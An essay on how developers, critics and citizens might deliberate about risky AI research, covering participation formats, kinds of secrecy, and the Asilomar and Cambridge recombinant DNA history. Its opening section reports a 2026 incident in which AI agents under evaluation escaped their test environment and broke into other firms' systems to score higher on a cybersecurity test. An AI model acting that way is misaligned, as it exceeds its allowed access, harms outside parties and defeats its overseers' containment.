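# How developers, critics and the public can deliberate together about risky AI research

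## What deliberation is for, and why secrecy makes it hard

Public deliberation about risky AI research is structured discussion in which developers, critics and ordinary citizens weigh reasons before judging whether, and on what terms, work that could cause serious harm should go ahead. Participants may change their minds, which distinguishes deliberation from polling people on opinions they already hold, lobbying for a fixed result or bargaining over concessions. Governments and civic groups have organised such discussions on subjects from school funding to abortion law. AI research adds a difficulty because much of the evidence about the danger is held by private companies, and some of it would be dangerous to publish.

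Research counts as risky here if doing or publishing it could harm people outside the laboratory who had no say in it. One current example is automating AI research itself. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use those models to help build the next ones. If AI systems came to do this work with less and less human labour, the result would be recursive self-improvement, and capabilities might grow faster than anyone could check them.

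Another example is testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer might have a model try to break into computer systems to learn whether it can. The purpose is protective, but the test itself can do damage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that agents it was testing had escaped their sealed environment and reached the internet, where they broke into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

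A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a one-sentence open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). CNN's headline goes further than the letter, which Nolan (2026) described more accurately in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as a request for the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

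SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories to the open letter on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by August 2. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. OpenAI backed the letter's aim in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories all work for companies that build frontier models, and they addressed one government. It remains open who should judge when to slow down, and whether anyone outside those companies and that government should take part.

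### What outsiders could add

Archon Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, starts by supposing that citizens are worth involving where the authorised decision makers fall short, who may lack knowledge, competence, public purpose, resources or the respect that makes others comply. AI developers know more about their systems than anyone else does. Outsiders have better grounds to doubt the developers' public purpose, because the companies profit from continuing the research, and to ask why people who bear the risk should accept the companies' judgement of it.

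Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that participation can improve legitimacy, justice and effectiveness. In his account, a policy is legitimate when citizens have good reasons to support or obey it, and a purely advisory forum can help with that. Improving justice takes more than advice. In Porto Alegre in Brazil, neighbourhood assemblies took over decisions about the city's capital budget from a council that patronage had corrupted, and the share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 percent. Fung thinks advice alone would have failed there, because those who benefit from exclusion typically ignore it. Participation can also make policy more effective by drawing on what citizens know. In Chicago, residents of 280 police beats meet their patrol officers and can report which park or house causes trouble.

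The argument from effectiveness applies less well to AI research than the argument from legitimacy. Fung cites the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches. Nobody has such first-hand knowledge of harm from an experiment that has not happened yet. Citizens can still say how much risk they would accept, for what benefit, and whom they would trust to oversee the experiment.

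Fung sorts participatory meetings by who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and what authority they have. He does not treat information as a separate dimension, and for a meeting about sewers or policing he hardly needs to, because residents can see local conditions for themselves. When some of the evidence is secret, two meetings can match on all three dimensions and still differ greatly if people at one read the test results and people at the other hear a company's account of them. The table therefore adds information as a fourth row to Fung's three.

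| Dimension | Steps on the scale |
|---|---|
| Who takes part (from most exclusive to most inclusive) | Expert officials; elected politicians; paid representatives of organised interests; unpaid citizens with a deep interest; a random sample; an open meeting with targeted recruitment; an open meeting; the public at large |
| How they communicate and decide (from least to most demanding) | Listening; stating preferences; developing preferences; voting or bargaining over settled preferences; deliberating towards agreement; applying technical expertise |
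| What authority they have (from least to most) | Educating themselves; influencing public opinion; advising officials; governing jointly with officials; deciding directly |
| What information they may see (added to Fung's three) | Published material; a summary that the host prepares; confidential documents under conditions; everything the developers see |

### Four formats

An unconference is a meeting whose participants propose and choose the agenda themselves, on the day or shortly before. Because no programme committee sets the schedule, a junior researcher can add a question that a senior one would have left out. The organisers still decide whom to invite. On Fung's scales, such a meeting develops the participants' views but seldom has authority over anyone else. The discussion is limited to information that participants have and are free to share, and a laboratory employee may be free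 to share much less than she knows.

A mini-public is a small group of citizens, chosen to mirror a population, who study a question and report on it. Organisers choose the members by sortition, a lottery usually adjusted so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and similar traits. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a long phase of learning and discussion that ends in joint recommendations to policymakers, and cites Irish examples on same-sex marriage, abortion and gender equality. Citizens' juries, panels and assemblies are all mini-publics. A Deliberative Poll also starts from a random sample, but it surveys the members before and after briefing and discussion and compares the change with a control group. Fung uses "mini-public" more loosely, to include open meetings and stakeholder bodies. Random selection gives the best guarantee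 of a representative group, but the members begin with little knowledge of the subject, so whoever writes the briefing strongly influences what they can consider.

Anyone may attend an open forum or public hearing, or at least submit a view. Fung points out that people who choose to come tend to be wealthier, better educated and more opinionated than those who don't, although Porto Alegre drew more of the poor because sanitation and housing mattered most to them. Most attendees listen, a few speak, and officials usually promise only to take the testimony into account. This format is the least suited to secret evidence, because whatever a witness says in open session reaches everyone, including people with bad intentions.

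A closed dialogue is a private meeting of invited people. In Fung's scheme, it most resembles negotiation among professional stakeholders, in which paid representatives of companies, campaign groups and agencies look for terms that all can accept. Because the host can vet each guest, the host can share more sensitive material. John Ferejohn writes in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk* that effective policy sometimes has to come from closed sessions among experts, but that these sessions can abuse the interests of people outside them.

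### Five kinds of secret

A laboratory may decline to show evidence for any of several reasons, and a remedy that works for one can be useless for another.

A trade secret, such as a training method, is worth money because competitors don't have it. Disclosure hurts the owner mainly when a rival learns the secret. A non-disclosure agreement removes much of the risk of sharing it with a panel of citizens, because the company can sue anyone who breaks the agreement and the citizens have no competing model to improve. Staff from another laboratory pose a greater risk, and the host may have to ask them to leave for part of the session.

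Security details describe how a company guards its systems, including weaknesses its engineers have not yet fixed. Attackers could exploit these details, but the danger often passes, so the natural remedies are to redact them or delay their release. People can also debate a policy without knowing its operational details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a state that plans a surprise operation against a local mafia. Announcing the date would let the gangsters hide, but needing to keep it secret does not make the operation unjust. Similarly, citizens can discuss how strictly a laboratory should isolate its tests without seeing the isolation plan.

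An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, such as a working method for turning a model into a capable attacker. A contract to keep it secret is weak protection, because a lawsuit comes after the leak and damages can't undo the spread. The hazard may also persist over time. The remedy is to limit how many people learn the details and how much each person learns. A few vetted readers might study the full material and tell the others what kind of harm they foresee, how likely they think it is and how sure they are. Because the others must take the readers' word, both sides need a say in choosing them.

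A state controls classified material, so neither the company nor the organiser of a meeting can release it, whatever agreements the participants sign. Either the participants must obtain security clearances, or officials must declassify the material or write a summary. Sometimes officials cannot explain a refusal without revealing the content. Under American freedom-of-information law, an authority may then give a "Glomar response", which neither confirms nor denies that a document exists. The Stanford entry argues that the public could accept this practice if it had openly discussed the grounds for refusal and procedural checks were in place.

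Unpublished incidents are accidents and near misses that a company has kept to itself, perhaps because it is embarrassed, fears legal claims or hasn't finished its own inquiry. Publication may do the company considerable harm, but outsiders are seldom endangered by knowing that an accident happened, and they may be endangered by not knowing. Critics can't ask for the record of an incident they have never heard of, though they can demand a trade secret they know exists. A non-disclosure agreement would only prolong the silence, but a duty to report would help, as would an outside investigator with the right to publish.

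Several of these reasons for secrecy can apply to one case. In the July break-in, the route the agents used to leave their test environment was a security detail while the gap stayed open. Their techniques may be an information hazard, and the design of the evaluation may be a trade secret. None of these reasons applies to the fact that the agents escaped and attacked other companies. If a company marks the whole file "confidential", it withholds that fact too, for reasons that apply only to other parts of the file.

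### What the rules of confidence protect

Organisers often respond to worries about secrecy by limiting what participants may repeat. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who was there. A researcher can voice a doubt about her own company's safety tests without being named in a newspaper, and others can still repeat the doubt. When a conversation is off the record, nobody may report anything from it unless the speaker agrees. This also protects the content, but only from publication. An official body can hear evidence in camera, which means in private. Its members can rely on that evidence in their findings while keeping it from the public, and they usually have legal powers to enforce the confidence, whereas the other two rules rely mostly on participants' good faith.

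These confidentiality rules make it safer for people to speak candidly, but none of them limits what a listener learns. An engineer who hears a rival's training method off the record cannot forget it back at work. The Chatham House Rule is about the worst choice for an information hazard, because it expressly allows people to reuse what they hear. An organiser who needs to contain dangerous knowledge has to do that earlier, by deciding who hears what.

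### Open and closed doors

The discussion itself can also be secret, and political theorists disagree about whether people reason better with an audience. Jon Elster's *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005) distinguishes reaching agreement by arguing, where people try to persuade each other with reasons, from reaching it by bargaining, where they exchange threats and promises. His 1995 lecture *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* compares how two assemblies combined arguing and bargaining.

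The convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787 met in secret. Elster finds both very fine rational discussion and very hard bargaining in James Madison's notes. The French constituent assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated in public, and its records contain neither. Every speaker appealed to the public interest, but many spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear, because radicals insisted on roll-call votes and the names of opponents then circulated in Paris. Elster concludes that secrecy favours bargaining but lets people change their minds, while publicity drives out the appearance of bargaining and encourages stubbornness and grandstanding. He recommends a mixture, with committees that meet in private and full sessions that meet in public, and thinks the makers of the Spanish constitution of 1978 may have come closest to the right balance.

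Elster also argues for having an audience. In a 1998 text quoted in the Stanford entry, he writes of "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Someone speaking in public has to present a selfish proposal as one that serves everybody, which rules out proposals that can't be presented that way. A speaker who has given a high-minded reason looks opportunistic if he drops it when it stops serving him. He may even come to believe it, since people find it uncomfortable to say one thing and think another.

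Madison later saw a drawback in the same pressure to be consistent. He thought that if members of the Constitutional Convention had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt bound to hold their positions, whereas secrecy left them free to yield to a better argument. The pressure that makes hypocrites act on the principles they profess also makes honest people stand by their early mistakes. Which effect matters more depends on which kind of participant one expects.

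Simone Chambers, in a 2004 article summarised in the Stanford entry, accepts that publicity can improve arguments. It encourages speakers to look for their best reasons, which she calls the Socratic effect, and for reasons that a wide and varied public could accept, which she calls the democratic effect. But audiences also reward what she calls plebiscitary reasons, which are shallow or manipulative and please a crowd. Private discussion allows people to raise narrower reasons, some of them merely self-interested, but it can also go deeper. Moving a debate into the open may therefore replace a deep reason that only some people share with a public but shallow one.

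The evidence is inconclusive. Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private, the reverse of what Elster's argument predicts. The Stanford entry calls this a serious challenge but warns against extrapolating from it. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that, at central banks, expert advisers concerned about their careers dissent less when the bank publishes its minutes. That finding applies most directly to laboratory staff, who also have careers to consider and whose employers have share prices or investors to protect.

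Legitimacy is at stake as well as the quality of discussion. *Public openness of deliberation* reports the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that deliberation must be public to generate legitimacy. *Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021), a chapter on legislatures, defends closed-door deliberation by elected representatives. That defence is harder to extend to a private meeting on AI, where a host chooses the participants and voters cannot remove them.

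The Philadelphia comparison is also limited because the delegates there argued about institutions, and none of them controlled the main evidence. In a closed meeting on AI research, only some participants have seen the test results. Meeting in private may let a developer admit to a doubt, but critics in the room still cannot weigh a result that the developer is not free to show them.

### Four tasks for an assembly

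How much this matters depends on what the participants have to decide. An August 2026 forum post on citizens' assemblies, which are the larger kind of mini-public and often meet for months, distinguished four tasks that people tend to group together as "AI governance".

One purpose of deliberation is to state values, meaning what a society wants from the technology and how much risk it will bear to get it. The post describes assemblies as exceptionally well suited to this. It cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while debating social justice and how to share burdens fairly. An assembly on AI could say how much danger to outsiders it would tolerate to test a model. For that, it would need an honest description of the kinds of harm and their rough likelihood, but not the exploit code.

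By contrast, to diagnose an incident like the agents leaving their enclosure in July, someone has to read the logs, understand the network and test competing explanations, often within days. According to the post, an assembly is the wrong body for this because it works slowly, its members lack the specialised knowledge, and giving them the necessary material might create new information hazards. Secrecy hinders this task most because the sensitive details are exactly what has to be studied. A summary without the technical detail can support a judgement about values, but anyone who uses it to diagnose the incident has to assume that its writer already found the cause.

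The post treats emergency response as a conflict between speed and democratic authority, and proposes that an assembly set limits in advance. Axios reported that Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. An assembly that had met beforehand could have decided what sort of event should lead to a pause and who may end it. It would not have needed secret documents, because the emergency would not yet have happened. Officials or companies would then act quickly within those limits. The weakness is that an assembly can only set limits for emergencies that somebody has described to it.

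The remaining task is to review afterwards whether an institution acted within accepted norms. Secrecy is less of an obstacle by then, because engineers can fix a weakness before the hearing and much of the file can then be released. Still, the reviewers depend on a record that the company under review may have written. An assembly can judge whether OpenAI's response was acceptable only if someone without a stake in the answer has established what the response was. Citizens therefore have their own reason to care about the promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a laboratory's systems.

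## Recombinant DNA, 1975 to 1977: a scientists' conference and a residents' board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genetic material from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Nobody knew how dangerous the new organisms might be, and finding out would have required the experiments people feared. In February 1975 leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules for their own research. The following year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether some of that research should go ahead at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

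### The pause before Asilomar

The dispute began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He wanted to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and after consulting colleagues Berg postponed the *E. coli* step. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He was not a neutral observer, since he ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, when it issued its rules for this work in 1976.

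By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing much easier. Scientists at a research conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards, and published their letter. The Academy put Berg in charge, and he chose the other members. Seven scientists met at MIT for one day in April 1974. Three months later they asked researchers worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

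The committee could not enforce this moratorium, but scientists universally adhered to it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. The pause was probably easier to accept because it was meant to be temporary. The committee's report also called for an international meeting early in 1975 to review the hazards, and it asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines.

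### Who came to Asilomar, and on what terms

Berg took suggestions for the guest list but made the final choice himself. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe three routes to an invitation. Session chairmen picked some people, others were doing or planning recombinant work, and the rest had expertise useful for judging its hazards. The organisers say they limited attendance to get "the most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks". The second criterion also meant that many participants had their own experiments at stake.

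The organisers counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The 134 non-media participants match the number of scientists given in Time's *DOOMSDAY*, but Fredrickson's list has 16 journalists. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a history of how scholars recorded the controversy, finds only three lawyers and one medical ethicist among the participants. Merck and General Electric each had an employee there. Nobody on the list attended on behalf of laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories.

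Even among the experts, different people knew most about splicing genes and about disease. Virologists, plasmid researchers and specialists in bacterial viruses barely knew one another's methods, and each group suspected that outsiders would restrict its work. The organisers had asked three working groups to draft recommendations beforehand. When the plasmid group presented a long and strict set, Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience with such organisms.

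Andrew Lewis, a junior NIH virologist, got the animal virus group to change its report. He refused to sign the first version and attached a page of his own, asking for safer carrier organisms before such experiments began. The next day the group issued an amended report that endorsed both physical barriers and weakened organisms, and nobody dissented. Fredrickson describes Lewis as the participant who held most steadfastly to a cautious view against prevailing opinion.

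The organisers controlled when news of the discussion came out, but did not limit what anyone in the room could learn. All the journalists accepted an embargo and could file nothing until the conference ended. They attended the sessions and could tape them to prepare their stories, but not for broadcast. The organisers made their own tapes for an archive and later proposed that the Academy forbid copying them. Any speaker could ask for the recorder to be stopped, but none did. An embargo suits participants who want to think aloud for a few days and then account publicly for what they said. It does not protect against an information hazard, because the information is just as harmful after the embargo ends.

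This mattered little at Asilomar, because the biologists were less afraid of published methods than of physical samples. Lewis had already faced that problem in 1971, when Cold Spring Harbor wanted samples of hybrid viruses he had studied. James Watson, the laboratory's director, complained that Lewis had not shared them and listed ways to force him. Lewis answered that he was reluctant to send them unless the recipients acknowledged the hazard and agreed to precautions. He sent samples the next month. NIH later adopted his idea of a signed agreement, but a number of researchers who signed did not keep to it.

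### A narrow agenda and a show of hands

David Baltimore, the MIT biologist who opened the meeting, told the participants that discussing the hazards mattered more than discussing the benefits or the science. The organisers took hazards to mean infection and contamination from laboratory work. Grace found that they explicitly excluded military use and the genetic engineering of human beings, both of which worried people at the time.

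The programme listed "ethical and legal concerns" as one of five subject areas, and a panel of lawyers spoke on the third evening. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, through government and the law. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, described the lawsuits they might face if somebody fell ill. In Fredrickson's account, the evening made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had begun. The talk of liability gave them a motive to agree but did not lead them to ask whether the work was desirable.

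That morning the participants had also received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The letter asked them to continue the moratorium until there were ways for the public to take part. The signatories included bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, who understood the science. The participants did not formally discuss the letter at the conference.

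The organising committee wrote a provisional statement overnight and handed it out on the final morning, with a noon deadline. When someone asked whether participants would vote on each paragraph, Berg said he preferred to reach consensus more informally. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, then forced a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. The argument over which experiments needed which precautions was much more heated, and one participant protested that the committee had prostituted his working group's statement.

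As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole document. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist whose work had helped start the field, objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording. An observer counted about four hands against. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, voted no, and two other participants later recalled doing the same.

The vote did not settle the statement's final text. Berg and colleagues report that the participants left the committee to redraft it based on the discussion, the votes and later written comments. The participants did not discuss the section on monitoring compliance. The committee dropped that section from the revised statement and sent the Academy its own proposal instead. After the Academy's review, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) published the result as *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference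 on recombinant DNA molecules*.

The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued the full guidelines on June 23, 1976, using the plasmid group's long report as a template. They combined physical containment, in levels from P1 to P4, with biological containment, meaning the use of organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, which gave it a means of enforcement that the conference lacked.

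In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of Science for the People, Park and Thacher (1977) complain that most members of the panel that wrote the recombinant DNA guidelines already used the technique or planned to. In their view, it was already settled that the work would go ahead. The conditions for doing it were still open to debate, and that debate soon moved to city halls.

### Cambridge appoints its residents

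Harvard planned to build a laboratory with P3 containment, the second-highest level, with air locks and restricted access. Leber puts the NIH funding for it at $500,000. Some of Harvard's biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan from a local newspaper, spoke to Hubbard and Wald, and pressed for public hearings.

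The city council held two hearings, on June 23 and July 7, 1976, before overflowing audiences. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. Vellucci made it the experts' job to be understood. In a transcript from MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a film of the hearings, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople.

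At the second hearing the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also decided to set up a review board. The moratorium lasted longer than three months, and the council took seven months to settle the matter.

James Sullivan, the city manager, appointed the board's members. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had turned down two other designs. Some people had urged him to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of scientists. Sullivan answered that the matter had come before the city because scientists disagreed, so it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He therefore approached residents "from different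 walks of life and different parts of the Community".

One official handpicked the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, so it was not a mini-public in the strict sense. The members included a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former city councillor, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. Calling the board "lay" also needs some qualification, because one member was a physician with a specialist certificate in infectious diseases, and another, Sheldon Krimsky, was a university teacher who became a historian of the controversy. The first chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members.

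Sullivan gave the board a question almost as narrow as the one at Asilomar, whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health, but he paid more attention to what information its members could see. They could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT, and could hire consultants with his approval. He also asked both universities to let the health commissioner attend safety committee meetings and to send him the minutes of every one. The board could not compel anyone to produce a document, but its members could check the universities' assurances against the universities' own records, which a panel that hears only presentations cannot do.

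### How the board weighed rival scientists

The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Witnesses included NIH officials, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Some sessions were open and others closed. Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, reports that the members met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides.

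In comments printed alongside Park and Thacher's article, Krimsky wrote that the members noticed that many of the experts' assurances of safety did not rest on hard data. Supporters of the research argued from analogy and evolutionary theory, or drew broad conclusions from a few results. Some members doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. The members also saw that the NIH guidelines focused on short-term dangers, whereas an organism might cause disease years after it escaped. They therefore recommended a national register of people who did the research, so that doctors could follow their health over the long term.

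The board's work is evidence that citizens can contribute more than legitimacy. Its members could not have designed a safer plasmid, but they could ask what evidence supported a claim, and they found an issue that the guidelines had treated lightly. They could do so partly because Cambridge had many scientists willing to contradict one another. Park and Thacher credit this local opposition for much of the board's critical approach. If the residents had heard experts from only one side, they might not have known what to question.

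The board reported to the council in January 1977 and concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH required. It wanted stronger safety committees in the universities, monitoring for escaped organisms, local health studies and a citywide biohazards committee. It also urged the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry, which had no duty to follow them.

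In February the council turned almost all of this into law. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the vote ensured the research would survive in the city. Vellucci had fought the research but, according to the Crimson, voted for the law in the end. A National Library of Medicine note identifies two rules that went beyond NIH's. Safety committees had to include members who represented laboratory technicians, and researchers had to have specific safety training. The first rule gave technicians, who had no representatives at Asilomar, a permanent seat on the committees.

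Sources disagree about how much the board changed. Park and Thacher call its conditions significantly stricter than NIH's, while the Harvard Crimson and Time call them only slightly stricter. The difference was probably small for a scientist at the bench and larger for the city, which now had the right to inspect and ask questions. Scientists on both sides respected the result. The Crimson reported praise from Wald, who opposed the research, and from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it.

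Leber argues that historians, the press, activists and Vellucci himself turned the episode into a model of public participation, and that the events were less revolutionary than the legend. Several of the historians had taken part in the controversy, and Krimsky had sat on the board he was judging. The account of how shrewdly the members questioned their witnesses depends mostly on Krimsky's word, but there is independent evidence for the council's ordinance and the praise from opposing scientists.

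### The quarrel over scientific self-regulation

Admirers of Asilomar say that scientists noticed a danger before anyone was harmed, stopped work voluntarily and wrote rules that governments then adopted. An essay for the fiftieth anniversary, republished in part by the Center for Genetics and Society, calls the meeting a near-mythic precedent. It concedes that self-regulation may bring public acquiescence and protect scientific autonomy for a while, but argues that self-regulation has bred distrust in the long run. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars of science and society have long criticised the conference as insular.

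The legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff and the historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut are two of the best-known critics. In a 2015 article on gene editing, they and Krishanu Saha argued that the scientists at Asilomar had defined the problem as laboratory accidents and so had decided for everyone which questions counted. That definition left out weapons and the deliberate release of engineered organisms. According to Leber, Charles Weiner, the historian who built MIT's archive of the controversy, wanted his interviews to refute the idea that science is neutral and free of values. If science is not neutral, scientists on a safety panel bring their interests as well as their knowledge.

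Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Berg later said the organisers deliberately left out the wider issues because time was short and the uses people feared were still remote. The record of the last morning gives this some support. Three and a half days were barely enough for 150 people to agree on containment, and a debate on eugenics or germ warfare would surely have used up the time.

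In *Trust in Science*, Guttinger (2017) argues that the moratorium succeeded because of a two-step containment strategy, and that this strategy does not transfer to editing human genomes. If he is right, calling a meeting "another Asilomar" gives little reason to expect similar success unless the new hazard can also be contained.

The defence treats what to discuss and whom to invite as a single decision. The Cambridge board also kept to safety, but it included no working molecular biologist and still reached a unanimous and usable conclusion. A narrow question may well help people to agree, but that does not mean only the researchers should answer it. The comparison is imperfect, since the board had months rather than days and could start from guidelines that scientists had already written.

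The agreement reached at Asilomar did not last once the participants went home. Fredrickson, who admired the conference, counts half a decade of recriminations before relations between science and society recovered. Disputes broke out in Cambridge and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In Ann Arbor, the university held a two-day forum with experts from across the country, and the audience stayed above 600 throughout. Two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously. The public could listen at the forum, whereas in Cambridge residents wrote the recommendations.

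The Cambridge board did not answer the critics' complaint about subject matter. Park and Thacher regretted that it had left aside who would profit from genetic engineering and how it would be used. In a passage of its report that Krimsky quotes, the board acknowledged that the ethical questions went beyond its charge and needed a much wider discussion. It added that the pursuit of knowledge cannot justify exposing the public to risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, shows that communities around Boston later questioned commercial laboratories about a broader set of issues than the scientists had raised in 1975.

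Cambridge became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, although many scientists had feared that outside control would drive the research away. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* summarises Scheffler's argument that the local rules helped because companies knew what the city would require of them. Two great universities and a good deal of investment also helped, so the city's success is stronger evidence that regulation was compatible with growth than that regulation caused it.

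### The model moves to AI

Grace wrote her 2015 study to find out whether Asilomar could guide people who worried about AI. She judged the risk from AI to be more novel than the risk from recombinant DNA, and noted that eminent biologists had led the effort in 1975 whereas AI researchers rarely led work on the dangers of AI. The difference in leadership has since shrunk, as the open letter by laboratory employees in July 2026 shows. The two cases still differ in funding. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies among the things that mattered at Asilomar, but frontier laboratories do not depend on government grants, so no agency can quickly make a conference statement binding on them by threatening to withhold money.

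In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, followed the example of the 1975 conference and invited more than a hundred people to Asilomar to discuss beneficial AI. Most were AI researchers from universities and companies, and the others included economists, lawyers and philosophers. Among the guests were DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. Developers and some of their critics met on equal terms, but the Institute had chosen all of them, and no citizens were selected by lot. The Institute again relied on invitations for its 2026 meeting in New Orleans.

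The Institute had a stricter rule for agreement than Berg's show of hands. Its staff collected proposals from existing reports on AI and asked the invitees for comments before the meeting. Small groups then revised the wording at Asilomar, and the organisers surveyed everyone present on the final versions. They kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 percent of the participants supported.

Unlike the biologists, the participants addressed weapons and ethics. One principle is that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and others deal with human values and with sharing the benefits of AI. A broad agenda therefore does not prevent agreement, but it seems to affect what people can agree on. The 1975 statement matched types of experiment to levels of containment, so a laboratory manager could tell whether her building complied. The 2017 principle on recursive self-improvement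 requires "strict safety and control measures" without specifying any. A 90 percent threshold favours such wording, because a specific measure gives people something to reject. This supports the case for a narrow agenda, though more for the sake of precision than of agreement.

Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", a summit that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, organised with colleagues. About 300 people attended, roughly twice as many as in 1975, including social scientists, ethicists, security specialists and artists. As in 1975, participants were invited rather than chosen by lot.

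The programme covered much of what the 1975 organisers had excluded. It included biological weapons alongside research on pathogens, partly because of the dispute over the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012. Other sessions dealt with AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, and organisms intended for release, whose risks laboratory containment cannot address. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, which they called entreaties, instead of accepting or rejecting a single statement. A funding agency that wanted rules to adopt the next day, as NIH had in 1975, would have had to choose among them.

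## AI safety unconferences: meetings whose participants set the agenda

At Asilomar the organisers chose which hazards to discuss, and the participants never formally discussed the open letter asking for public involvement. At an unconference, anyone who agreed with such a letter could announce a session about it, and anyone interested could attend. OpenAI tried the format with machine learning researchers in 2016, and people worried about AI safety have since held several unconferences.

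### The Open Space method

Most unconferences use some version of Open Space Technology, a procedure that the consultant Harrison Owen developed in 1985. He had noticed that people at his conferences preferred the coffee breaks to the formal presentations, according to *Open Space Technology*, a wiki entry from UNITAR, the United Nations training institute. The procedure needs little more than chairs, paper and a blank wall.

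*A Brief User's Guide to Open Space Technology* (Owen, 2020) describes how to run such a meeting. The participants, about 20 to 400 or more, sit in a circle. The leader states the theme and points to a blank wall, which will become the agenda. Anyone who wants to discuss something writes a short title on a sheet of paper, signs it, reads it out and tapes it up. That person must convene the discussion and record its results. Once all the sheets are up, the convenors add a time and place to each, and everyone signs up for whatever interests them. If two sessions clash, people ask the convenors to merge or move them.

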